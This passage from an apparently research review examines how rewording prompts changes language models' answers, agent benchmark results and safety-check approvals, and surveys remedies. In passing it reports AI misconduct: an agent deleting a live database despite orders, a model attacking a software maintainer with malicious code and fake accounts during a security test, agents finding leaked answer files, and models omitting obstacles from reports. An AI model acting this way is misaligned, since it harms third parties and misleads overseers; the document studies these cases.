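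- **Seed variation:** how much a model's answers differ over ten runs of one prompt. A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices.
- **Prompt variation:** how much they differ across 30 versions of the standing instructions, made from three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) and ten descriptions of the respondent.
- **Between-model variation:** how much the models' average answers differ from one another.

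They then combined these into a ratio:

noise-to-signal ratio = (seed variation + prompt variation) / between-model variation

For example, Phi3-Mini rated how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 to 10. Its seed variation was 1.40 and its prompt variation 1.51, which add up to 2.91. The models' averages had a standard deviation of 2.16, so the ratio is 2.91 / 2.16, or about 1.35. A ratio above 1 means the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models, so a single answer is a poor way to tell them apart.

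The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 model-question pairs that had enough valid answers. The median ratio was 0 for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-3B, 0.46 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.14 for GPT-4o and 1.65 for Yi-6B. Claude's figure is a lower bound because its seed variation is zero by construction: Anthropic doesn't let callers set a seed, and the researchers ran Claude with settings meant to be deterministic.

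Adding the two kinds of noise makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Independent sources of error partly cancel out, so the usual method is to square them, add the squares and take the square root. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the simple sum as a cautious upper bound. With the usual method, Phi3-Mini's ratio falls to 0.95, and only about 37 of the 49 pairs with ratios above 1 stay above it, which is still nearly a third of all pairs.

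A model can also have a low ratio and still be sensitive to wording. On homosexuality, Claude gave a different rating from its original one under 25 of the other 29 prompts, but its ratio was only 0.57 because the models differed so much from one another.

Some of the 30 versions also gave the model a reason to answer differently. One described the respondent as "a world citizen", and another as "an average person". A human asked to answer as a world citizen might well report less national pride. Even a perfectly stable answer may not reflect a value that guides what the model does. Nguyen and Ahmad describe their ratio as a test of reliability, which is necessary but not sufficient for measuring values.

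### Large effects with a hundred runs per wording

In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) placed nine models in three simulated jobs, each ending in a dilemma. In the first, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak but has orders to wait for legal review. In the second, an agent decides whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, an agent decides whether to answer a question about data policies directly or send a link. Each dilemma had five levels of severity and five paraphrases. They ran each wording 100 times, enough to rule out chance as the main explanation for differences between wordings.

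At each level of severity, the researchers calculated how often a model took a given action under each paraphrase. They then subtracted the variance that 100 runs would produce by chance to estimate the variance between wordings. The table shows each model's largest gap between two paraphrases at the same level.

| Model | Largest gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97 |
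| Kimi K2.6 | 88 |
| GLM 5.1 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75 |
| Llama 3.3 | 73 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 55 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 46 |

Each figure is the largest gap among 15 combinations of dilemma and severity, so it overstates the typical effect. But chance alone would rarely produce a gap above 25 points, even as the largest of 15.

A gap of 99 points means that Claude took the action in at least 99 of 100 runs under one paraphrase and in at most 1 of 100 under another. A trustor who had seen only one of these wordings would have found Claude almost perfectly consistent and had no warning that it behaved differently under the other. Libert and colleagues also score how decisive each model is, but they average over the paraphrases first. A model that always acts under some wordings and never under others can therefore appear indecisive, even though its behaviour under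 each wording is entirely predictable.

Erratic behaviour sometimes became consistent when a case had a clear answer. GPT-5.4 had been erratic in the data-policy job, but once the researchers added facts that made all parties agree on one option, it chose that option every time. Claude, by contrast, had consistently given customers a direct answer, and it sometimes still did so even after being told that the internal documents contained errors and that the customer would prefer the link.

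In a separate test, the researchers reworded a published scenario in which an agent can profit from insider trading. Llama 3.3 70B broke the law in 0% to 88.7% of runs, depending on the version of the scenario. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B never did so in 27,000 trials. The results don't show whether these three models have a robust disposition against insider trading or have learned to recognise this particular scenario. Only a robust disposition would reassure someone relying on a model when it faces a temptation it has not seen before.

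### Experiments that found little effect

Other recent studies found that paraphrase made little difference. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the same moral verdict to both wordings in at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrases, although with only ten pairs that rate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that rewording produced statistically significant shifts in 10% of its tests, where about 5% would be expected by chance. Changing the setting in which the model was working produced them in 37%.

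Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, used a stronger design. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 50 medical dilemmas, each with two defensible treatments, reworded the phrases that carried the ethical conflict, and ran every version ten times. When they repeated the original, 3% of decisions differed from the model's usual one. With paraphrases, the average share stayed below 9% and hardly depended on how many words had changed. It rose sharply only when the researchers reversed the meaning, for instance by making the patient prefer the other treatment. Their statistical test found no difference between paraphrase and repetition, but it compared ranks, so it could have missed a few dilemmas in which one paraphrase overturned the decision.

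The most careful check on the paraphrases themselves is in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, by Li, Chen and colleagues (October 2026). They asked models what to deal with first when a person or animal is in little danger but an object is about to be damaged. In one case, a dog stands calmly in shallow water next to an e-book reader that has just fallen in. Four human raters always chose the object, while the models often chose the person or animal.

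One model rewrote all 285 prompts, with instructions to keep every fact and the order of the two options. Two other models then checked that each rewrite kept the meaning and constraints, read as natural English and really changed the wording. The researchers accepted the 262 rewrites that passed every check from both models. They also read 50 of these and found no changes in meaning. They ran each accepted rewrite four times and compared the results with four runs of the original prompt.

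| Model | Person or animal first, original | Paraphrase | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.1 (−5.6 to +3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 (−22.3 to +9.8) |

All four intervals include zero. The result for Jev, a model that returns a structured choice instead of text, is compatible with a fall of 22 points, so it is weak evidence either way. Li and colleagues conclude only that the models were robust to these rewrites, and caution that other rewording could have an effect.

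Their caution is justified, because these are averages over 262 prompts and changes in opposite directions cancel out. Under each wording, GLM chose the person or animal at least once in four runs on 40.1% of the prompts, but these may not have been the same prompts. GLM was also one of the two models that checked the paraphrases, so the filter may have favoured rewrites that GLM treats as equivalent.

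### Which designs are informative

| Study | Runs per wording | Check on the rewordings | Tested a real change of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA project | 20 for originals, 4 for variations | None reported | No |
| Alhetelah and Ahmad | 1 | One author | No |
| Nguyen and Ahmad | 10 for one wording, 1 for each of 30 | Fixed list of instructions | No |
| Libert and colleagues | 100 | None reported | Yes |
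| Chandak and colleagues | 10 | None reported | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | 4 | Two models, and the authors for 50 | Yes |

Repeated runs and checked paraphrases matter most when a study finds an effect, because they show whether repetition alone or a change of meaning could have produced it. When a study finds no effect, the last column matters more. A model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly stable under paraphrase, so the experimenter needs to show that the model's choices change when the facts do. Li and colleagues showed this with scenes that put the person or animal in real danger. The four models in the paraphrase test chose the person or animal in 95% to 100% of those runs.

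The size of the rewrite may explain much of the difference between the large and small effects. Chandak and colleagues changed one phrase at a time and kept the rest of the case fixed, and Li and colleagues kept the options in order. Libert and colleagues rewrote whole scenarios, and in their insider-trading test, changing the wording and sentence structure had much stronger effects than renaming the company or the agent. A full rewrite is also more likely to change the meaning by accident, so without an independent check that the meaning stayed the same, we can't tell how much of the 99 points is prompt sensitivity.

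Libert and colleagues also report the worst case, while the other two studies report averages. An average can stay steady even if one wording reverses a single decision.

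## Agents at work: reworded tasks and changed instructions

Most of the tests described so far ended in a single answer or choice. An agent at work makes a long series of choices, so an early misreading can lead to further mistakes. But a tool may also return something that exposes the misreading and gives the agent a chance to recover. We can't learn from exam questions and dilemmas which of these effects matters more.

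### Fifteen models on two kinds of job

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested as agents 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, already have successors.

Rabanser and colleagues tested the agents on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of questions that require searching the web, reading files or running code, and the agent must match a short answer exactly. The study used 165 of these questions. In τ-bench, the agent works in an airline's customer service, where it talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. It succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state. The study used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24.

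The protocol has five runs of each task in its original wording and five rewordings, which GPT-4o wrote. The rewordings imitate people typing in a hurry, with typos, abbreviations, missing words and sentence fragments. In τ-bench, the simulated customer used this style throughout the conversation. Separate tests made tools fail or changed the format of the data the tools returned.

The score for rewording is a ratio with a cap:

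prompt robustness = min(accuracy with reworded tasks / accuracy with original tasks, 1)

Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, answered 79.2% of the GAIA questions correctly in their original wording. Its ratio is 0.88, so it answered about 70% correctly after rewording. The score for tool faults is calculated the same way.

The team publishes figures for individual models in an online dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The table below draws on its *Provider* page for Google, its *Benchmark* page for GAIA, and its *Agent* and τ-bench pages for GPT-5.5. A score of 1.00 means no loss.

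| Model | GAIA accuracy | GAIA, faults | GAIA, rewording | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench, faults | τ-bench, rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.97 | 0.69 | 59.0% | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.95 | 0.82 | 71.8% | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.99 | 0.86 | 82.1% | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 1.00 | 0.88 | 80.8% | 1.00 | 0.92 |
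| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 1.00 | 0.91 | 79.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On GAIA, the ratios for rewording ran from 0.66 to 1.00 across all 15 models. Accuracy predicted these ratios poorly. Two agents with similar accuracy, 68.5% and 73.3%, had ratios of 0.77 and 0.96.

Rabanser and colleagues describe the newest models' gains in prompt robustness as generally modest. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy on GAIA rose by nearly 24 percentage points, while the ratio rose only from 0.82 to 0.86. The newer model lost slightly more accuracy to rewording, about 11 points compared with 9, because it had more correct answers to lose. OpenAI's models improved more on τ-bench, from a ratio of 0.87 for GPT-5.2, as listed on Princeton's page for that model, to 1.00 for GPT-5.5.

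### Why tool faults seemed to do less harm

Most of the models coped better with failing tools than with a rephrased request, which Rabanser and colleagues call counterintuitive. But the two tests were not equally severe. The software gave each tool call a 20% chance of running into a fault. According to the published pseudocode, it then retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery, before it passed an error to the agent. The chance that a call ended in an error the agent could see was therefore

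0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

or about 2%. An agent that made 20 calls would have had roughly a one in three chance of meeting any error at all, whereas the rewording affected every task. The comparison shows that these agents tolerate occasional faults, and a harsher fault test could have reversed the order.

Which changes lowered success most also varied between models. On τ-bench, rewording did not lower GPT-5.5's success rate, but changing the format of the tool data, for instance from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM", lowered it by 8%.

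Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rewording hurts performance more on GAIA because its tasks are more open-ended. An airline agent has only a few valid ways to change a booking, so it may still make the right change even if it reads the request slightly differently. An agent searching the web can take a different approach and build on its first mistake. The Gemini results only partly support this idea, since two of the four models had slightly lower ratios on τ-bench than on GAIA.

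Some of the loss on GAIA may come from exact-match scoring and leaked answers rather than from agents misunderstanding the request. Exact matching can mark a correct answer wrong if a casual rewrite leaves out the formatting instructions. The team also found that agents could reach a file containing the correct answers and often went straight to online copies of the test. An agent that finds an answer by searching for the question's exact words will do worse when those words change, which would look like prompt sensitivity. The team closed the routes it had found before the final version, but the agents may still have found other copies, or the models may have seen the questions in training.

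Some of the rewordings change the task. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewording printed in the paper mentions France and asks about Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify either. In an airline example, written in a stronger style that the main results did not use, three checked bags became three bags "total", which could include hand luggage. The first change would make the task easier, and the second could make a reasonable agent fail. The filtering the paper describes removed stray formatting and very short rewordings, so it would catch neither change.

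### What repeated runs add

The agents also disagreed with themselves when nothing had changed. For a task that an agent completes in a share p of its runs, Rabanser and colleagues define

consistency = (2p − 1)²

The score is 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, 0.36 if four runs out of five succeed, and 0 if the runs split evenly. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.60 on GAIA, the lowest of the five models in the table, although it had the highest ratio for rewording. Its average success rate held up well when tasks were reworded, but its results on individual questions varied more from run to run than the other models' results did.

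GPT-5.5 scored 0.829 for consistency on τ-bench. The protocol calls for five runs, but this score and the model's accuracy of 79.5% fit three runs of each task, with 62 successes in 78 attempts and mixed results on 5 of the 26 tasks. GPT-5.2's figures also fit three runs, with 47 successes before rewording and 41 after, so its ratio of 0.87 would reflect a difference of six successes. Run-to-run variation could explain much of that difference, since GPT-5.2's results were mixed on 6 of the 26 tasks even before rewording.

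The cap makes random variation look like a small loss of accuracy. Suppose rewording has no effect on two agents, but luck puts one of them 10% above its original accuracy and the other 10% below. The cap lowers the first ratio from 1.10 to 1.00 and leaves the second at 0.90, so the average is 0.95 instead of 1.00.

A ratio of 1 can also hide large changes, because it compares averages. Suppose the supplier agent handles ten orders and always produces the same result for a given order and wording.

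| Orders | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Delivers | Fails |
| 5 and 6 | Delivers | Delivers |
| 7 to 10 | Fails | Delivers |

The agent delivers six of ten orders under each wording, so its prompt robustness is a perfect 1. But under the new wording, it delivers only two of the six orders it delivered under the original.

The share of successes that survive, 2/6 in this example, would be more useful to a buyer who wants only one of the orders. Researchers would have to compare it with the share that survives an unchanged rerun.

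A weak agent can also get a perfect prompt-robustness ratio. Princeton's page on Claude 3 Haiku, a model from March 2024, shows 20.5% accuracy on τ-bench and a prompt robustness of 1.00.

### Rewording a safety check

In 2025, a coding assistant made by Replit deleted a company's live database despite instructions forbidding it. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that testing with rephrased instructions would reveal whether agents consistently obey such a prohibition. Their experiment didn't test this, because it reworded what the customer or user wanted and left the agent's rules unchanged.

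In *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (October 2026), Hu and Ramachandran studied small jobs that the software around an agent might hand to a cheap model. In one of these jobs, the model reads a command the agent proposes to run and either approves it or passes it to a person. Hu and Ramachandran wrote one instruction for this job and three paraphrases, then tested all four on seven small open models. The table gives the lowest and highest approval rates across the four wordings.

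| Model | Safe commands approved | Dangerous commands approved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.9% to 100% | 1.2% to 100% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 61.9% to 100% | 13.0% to 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.6% to 99.3% | 2.5% to 56.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.0% to 100% | 22.2% to 52.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.1% to 100% | 42.6% to 93.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 63.0% to 92.0% |

Qwen3-0.6B passed nearly every command to a person under the original instruction and approved every command under another wording. Its average success rate across safe and dangerous commands was about 51% under the original instruction and 50% under the other, roughly what random guessing would achieve. Because the model could barely tell safe commands from dangerous ones, it gave nearly all of them the same answer, which changed with the wording.

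The same explanation doesn't work for Qwen3-8B, which could evidently distinguish dangerous commands from safe ones. Hu and Ramachandran also compared the probabilities the model gave to the two answers. Under the original instruction, these probabilities ranked a dangerous command as riskier than a safe one about 96% of the time, compared with 55% for Qwen3-0.6B. The wording seems to have changed how dangerous a command could be and still get Qwen3-8B's approval.

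This would be hard to see in an ordinary record. Most commands in daily use are harmless, and Qwen3-8B approved at least 95% of the safe ones under all four wordings. A trustor could watch hundreds of correct approvals and learn very little about whether the model would approve a fifth of dangerous commands or half.

Llama 3.2 1B was perfectly stable because it never approved anything. When the same model had to choose a tool, its accuracy ranged from 55.1% to 91.3% depending on the wording. Scores for deciding what to save to memory were much steadier, and no model's score moved by more than 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. A trustor therefore can't assume that a model's prompt sensitivity on one job applies to another.

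No model passed on any of the four jobs under any wording. To pass, a model had to match simple programs that use no language model, by a margin that chance could not explain. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, so the results concern cheap helpers and provide little evidence about the leading models that usually run an agent. A trustor may still unknowingly depend on such a helper if the trustee's operator uses one to approve actions.

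### Reports from developers and evaluators

Developers see how their agents behave in products, with the full standing instructions and real work to do. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that in two of its tests, these two models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file that stopped the work, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI says instructions it added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

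A good record in Codex therefore reflects the model and those instructions together. Another company could build a supplier agent on the same model without the instructions, and that agent might not disclose a missing shipment.

The added instructions change the meaning of the prompt, so the result is not evidence of prompt sensitivity. A trustor would like to know whether the exact words matter. OpenAI could test this by running the same tasks many times with no added instruction, with its own version, and with several checked paraphrases. If some paraphrases worked much worse, an operator could bring the omissions back just by tidying up its instructions.

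The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a more direct comparison. In July 2026, during one of the institute's security tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. This did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

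This is the reverse of prompt sensitivity, because the model's behaviour stayed the same when the added statement gave it a strong reason to act differently. A trust model that rewarded only stability would count this in the language model's favour. The language model may have understood the statement but given it too little weight, or it may have thought the statement was part of the test and not believed it.

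Controlled rewording could help separate these explanations. The institute could state the same fact in several ways, and in other runs add evidence that the person was real. If the attack rate fell only when the evidence was convincing, disbelief would be the more likely explanation. If the rate varied between statements that gave the same evidence, the wording itself would matter, and a single replay would be a poor guide to how often the model attacks.

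One incident report is enough to show that a model can behave in a certain way outside a benchmark. Another operator can't use it to estimate how often that behaviour will occur, because the report covers only the prompts in use at the time and was usually written because something went wrong. Comparing incident counts from two operators doesn't isolate the effect of wording either, since their tasks, tools and users will also differ.

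## Why equivalent prompts produce different behaviour, and what reduces it

Test results show how often a change of wording has altered a model's behaviour. To judge when this is likely to happen again, a trustor needs some idea of why an edit to the prompt changes the answer.

### From an edit to a different answer

Suppose a buyer's agent writes "Order - 40 chairs" instead of "Order: 40 chairs". The edit first changes the tokens, to a degree that depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. According to *TokSuite* (2025), some tokenizers reduce every run of spaces to a single space, so an extra space never reaches the model, while others preserve each one. *Say Anything but This* (2026) identifies pairs of tokens that differ only in a leading space as a main cause of the failures in its tests. A typo can do more damage because it may split a familiar word into several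 fragments.

The model turns each token into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and updates these lists layer by layer. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) found that small changes to the tokens have larger effects in deeper layers. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities.

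Almost any edit will therefore change the probabilities slightly, but the most probable token changes only if the edit closes the gap between the top two. That gap is easiest to measure in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, which equals the difference between the two tokens' logits. Suppose the supplier agent is about to start its reply with either "Yes" or "Unfortunately", and a rewording lowers the log-odds of "Yes" by 0.1.

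| "Yes" and "Unfortunately" before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | "Yes" and "Unfortunately" after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% and 49% | 0.04 | −0.06 | 48.5% and 51.5% |
| 95% and 5% | 2.94 | 2.84 | 94.5% and 5.5% |

At temperature 0, the agent in the first row switches from accepting the order to declining it, and the agent in the second row still accepts. Reversing the second agent's choice would take a shift of 2.94, more than 70 times the shift required in the first row. At temperature 1, where the software picks each token with its stated probability, the agent in the first row accepts about half the time under either wording, so the trustor sees run-to-run variation and hardly any effect of wording.

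*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) derives a formula for how many choices flip when small random shifts disturb them. It amounts to

flip rate ≈ (density of near-ties × average size of shift) / 2

The density is the share of choices whose gap is close to zero, divided by the width of that range in log-odds. If 2% of choices have a gap below 0.1, the density is 0.2, and shifts averaging 0.1 would flip about 1% of all choices. The formula concerns models compressed to save memory, and it may not apply to a thorough rewrite of a prompt, which can cause large and systematic shifts.

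Ok and colleagues found that a model is more likely to change its answer when the options are reordered if its two leading options are nearly tied. When a random question on which a model switched options was compared with a random one on which it did not, the switched question had the smaller gap between its two leading options about 85% of the time in the median case. The pattern also held among questions that the model got wrong in every order, so question difficulty alone does not explain it.

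### How one token redirects a long answer

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, isolated the effect of near-ties by keeping the prompt fixed and switching only between two formats for storing numbers. They tested six small open models and always took the most probable token. With TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), 59 of 100 answers to school arithmetic problems differed between the formats. At the token where these answers diverged, the median gap in log-odds between the two most probable tokens was about 0.00001, and 30 of the 59 were exact ties in one format. In comparable answers that did not diverge, the median gap was 5.9, which makes the top token about 365 times as probable as the second.

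Answers can diverge very early. In *Precision on Demand* (2026), making a small model's weights less precise typically changed its answer only about two tokens in. Every later token then depends on the changed text. A supplier agent that starts with "Yes" will probably go on to give a delivery date, while one that starts with "Unfortunately" will probably give a reason for refusing.

Most splits matter less than that. Du and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical programs in both number formats for only 26.2% of coding tasks, but the programs passed or failed alike on 97.6%. On the arithmetic problems, however, 19% of its answers changed between right and wrong. A near-tie makes a token easy to flip, but the flip matters much only if the two tokens lead to different answers. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) found that many of the tokens at which an answer changes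 course had a high probability, so the tokens that matter most to an answer are often not the ones that flip most easily.

### Liu and Chu's bound

When two answers are nearly tied, a small shift is enough to change which one the model gives. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, ask why two prompts with the same meaning produce any shift. They treat the part of the model above a chosen layer as a function that takes the internal representation at that layer, h, and returns the logarithm of the probability π of a particular next token, y. Two wordings of a prompt give two representations, h₀ and h₁.

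A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by a straight line. Here it gives

log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇ log π(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, a list showing how fast the log probability rises as each number in h increases. The dot means that we multiply matching entries of the two lists and add up the results. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, such a sum can never be larger than the product of the two lists' lengths (written ‖ ‖), so approximately

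|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

In a representation with only two numbers, a gradient of (3, 4) has length 5. If two wordings differ by (0.2, −0.1), the difference has length of about 0.22, and the bound, which is the product of the two lengths, is about 1.12. The actual change is 3 × 0.2 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.2. When the bound is high, the change in probability can be large, but it can also be small.

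Liu and Chu tested this on 11 small open models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, none with more than 4 billion parameters. They put 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks into 12 templates, with the correct option's letter as y. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between two wordings of a question grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank over the same layers, but not enough to stop the bound from rising. In an image classifier they examined, by contrast, pictures of the same class moved closer together over most of the layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because the models spread equivalent prompts apart.

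In most cases typos moved the representation furthest, followed by changes of spacing and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. This fits the benchmark results, where damaged words generally did more harm than paraphrase. (The paper contradicts itself on whether rearranging a template has more effect than replacing a word with a synonym.)

They also replaced one prompt's representation at a chosen layer with the other's. In Qwen1.5-4B, this reduced the average difference in log probability from 2.49, a factor of 12 in probability, to 1.66 when done a quarter of the way up the layers, 1.06 halfway up and 0.73 three quarters of the way up. The pattern was the same in all 11 models. This confirms that wording affects the output through the representation, which must be true because the output depends on nothing else. The larger reduction at later layers is also unsurprising, because a replacement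 just before the output would remove the difference completely.

The comparison with the image classifier is less reliable. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's representations to length 1, so two of them can be at most 2 apart. A distance of 70 means that they did not scale the language models' representations in the same way. Some of the growth in distance may therefore come from the representations getting longer rather than from their directions moving further apart. The Taylor approximation is also accurate only when the two representations are close, but the main finding is that they end up far apart.

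Another reason for doubt is that some templates ended with "Answer:", which invites a letter, while others stopped after the last option. A lower probability for the correct letter may only mean that the model was more likely to begin its reply with another word. Like the scoring problems that Hua and colleagues found, this would make a model look less certain of its answer than it is.

Even a perfect version of the bound would cover only a single token. A trustor could not use it to predict which wording will make an agent keep its promise, or whether a change in one token's probability will alter a decision that takes hundreds of tokens to reach.

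### Wordings that each give a steady answer

Near-ties do not easily explain cases where a model behaves consistently under each wording but differently between them. For example, Libert and colleagues found a 99-point gap between two paraphrases with Claude Sonnet 4.6. If a single token determined the behaviour at temperature 1, its probability would have had to fall from about 99% to about 1%, and its log-odds from about 4.6 to about −4.6. A shift that large would reverse most choices the model makes confidently.

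*When Stability Fails* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a task where models picked 20 genes from a table. Two prompts differed only in whether they stressed statistical significance or effect size. For some models, the two resulting lists shared very few genes, even though each prompt gave highly stable lists across repeated runs. A biologist might also choose different genes after such a change of emphasis.

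This suggests another explanation, that the wording affects which task the model identifies from the prompt. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) argues for this view. It could explain why GPT-5.2 cooperated in most rounds when its persona was written as a paragraph but in few when it was written as a bulleted list, if the list made the game look more like a contest. Nobody has shown that this happened. The explanation is also easy to apply after the fact, and it will be of little use in deciding whether to trust a model until someone uses it to predict which rewordings change behaviour.

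### Clearer prompts or easier tasks

If some wordings leave a model less room for interpretation, people could reduce prompt sensitivity by writing better prompts. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, offer the largest body of evidence for this. They took 12,000 instructions and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each one ten times. Qwen-plus answered all 132,000 versions, and Grok 4 Fast scored the answers from 1 to 100. For each instruction, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of its 11 scores. Across instructions, the two were closely related:

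mean score = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation

The relationship accounts for 70% of the variance in mean scores. Xie and colleagues call it a scaling law. They attribute it partly to the wording of the prompts, since the instructions with high and stable scores contained more technical terms and explicit directions such as "compare and contrast".

Differences in task difficulty would produce the same link between higher average scores and less variation. Each data point is a different task, so an instruction may score well under all 11 wordings because the task is easy for Qwen-plus. The link is also partly arithmetic. If ten answers score 90 and one scores 20, the low score reduces the mean from 90 to about 84 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to about 20. The scoring probably added variation too, because the judge was instructed to use the full scale and to give different scores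 even for subtle differences. Some rewrites deliberately made the request vague, which can change what counts as a good answer.

A second experiment is more informative because it changed the prompt but kept the underlying request. A program added technical terms and explicit directions to prompts, with 2,000 samples for each type of task. The table shows the judge's scores.

| Task | Mean before | Mean after | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
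|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 73.5 | 80.3 | 14.2 | 9.5 |
| Code writing | 77.2 | 83.2 | 13.0 | 7.7 |
| Format conversion | 80.8 | 84.7 | 11.8 | 8.4 |
| Mathematics | 75.7 | 78.5 | 13.1 | 10.1 |
| Health and medicine | 83.5 | 81.5 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 78.9 | 72.6 | 9.1 | 4.3 |

More specific prompts made the scores steadier in all six areas, but the answers got worse in two of them. Some of the steadiness comes from asking for something narrower. In one example, a request for a function that sorts a list became a request that named QuickSort, a particular sorting method. Human programmers would also give more uniform answers to the second request. So clearer prompts seem to help, but the correlation across 12,000 tasks is poor evidence of how much.

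### Calibration and voting

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared remedies on eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It used 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, each in ten formats, and measured whether each remedy reduced the difference in performance between the best and worst formats.

| Remedy | How it works | Models with a clearly smaller spread | Main drawback |
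|---|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Subtracts the model's average leaning towards each answer | 6 of 8 | Works badly when one answer is far more common |
| Averaging over templates | Averages the answer probabilities from several formats | 4 of 8 | One bad format can lower accuracy |
| Training on varied formats | Adjusts a small set of added parameters | 1 of 8 | Gains in accuracy depend on suitable training data |

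Batch calibration also raised accuracy on all eight models and takes almost no extra computation. However, it assumes that the possible answers are about equally common. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one answer correct 90% of the time, calibration's performance fell more than any other method's. Similarly, if a supplier can fill nine orders out of ten, calibration might push it towards refusing orders it could fill.

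Calibration and averaging both need the model's probabilities, which commercial services often withhold. For GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, the researchers therefore used majority voting, which needs only the answers. This method involves putting the same question to the model in several formats and taking the most common answer.

On ten of the tasks, the average spread without voting was 3.2 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. The spread for the two larger models could still reach 8 to 10 points on individual tasks. Voting reduced their averages to 1.8 and 2.8 points, narrowed the spread in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task, and left accuracy almost unchanged. Both models date from 2025 or earlier, so the spread may be different in current models.

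Voting requires running the model once for each format, and it has to happen before the agent acts. For example, an operator can ask its agent five times whether to accept an order, but the agent should send only one reply to the order.

### Training on many wordings

Training could remove the need for repeated queries. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) groups existing training methods into three kinds. The simplest shows the model each example in several wordings. Another penalises the model when its output probabilities differ between wordings, and a third trains it to form similar internal representations of equivalent prompts.

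Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), compares all three with a new approach. Training calculates how every parameter should change for each wording. In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two wordings gave changes in opposite directions for 57% of the parameters, so averaging the changes cancelled out much of the adjustment.

The new method, Prompt-TIES, first discards the smallest 20% of each wording's adjustments. For each parameter, it then picks the direction, up or down, with the larger total adjustment and averages only the adjustments in that direction. If three wordings produce adjustments of +4, +3 and −2, the ordinary average is about 1.7, while Prompt-TIES uses 3.5. A variant, Prompt-DARE, discards adjustments at random.

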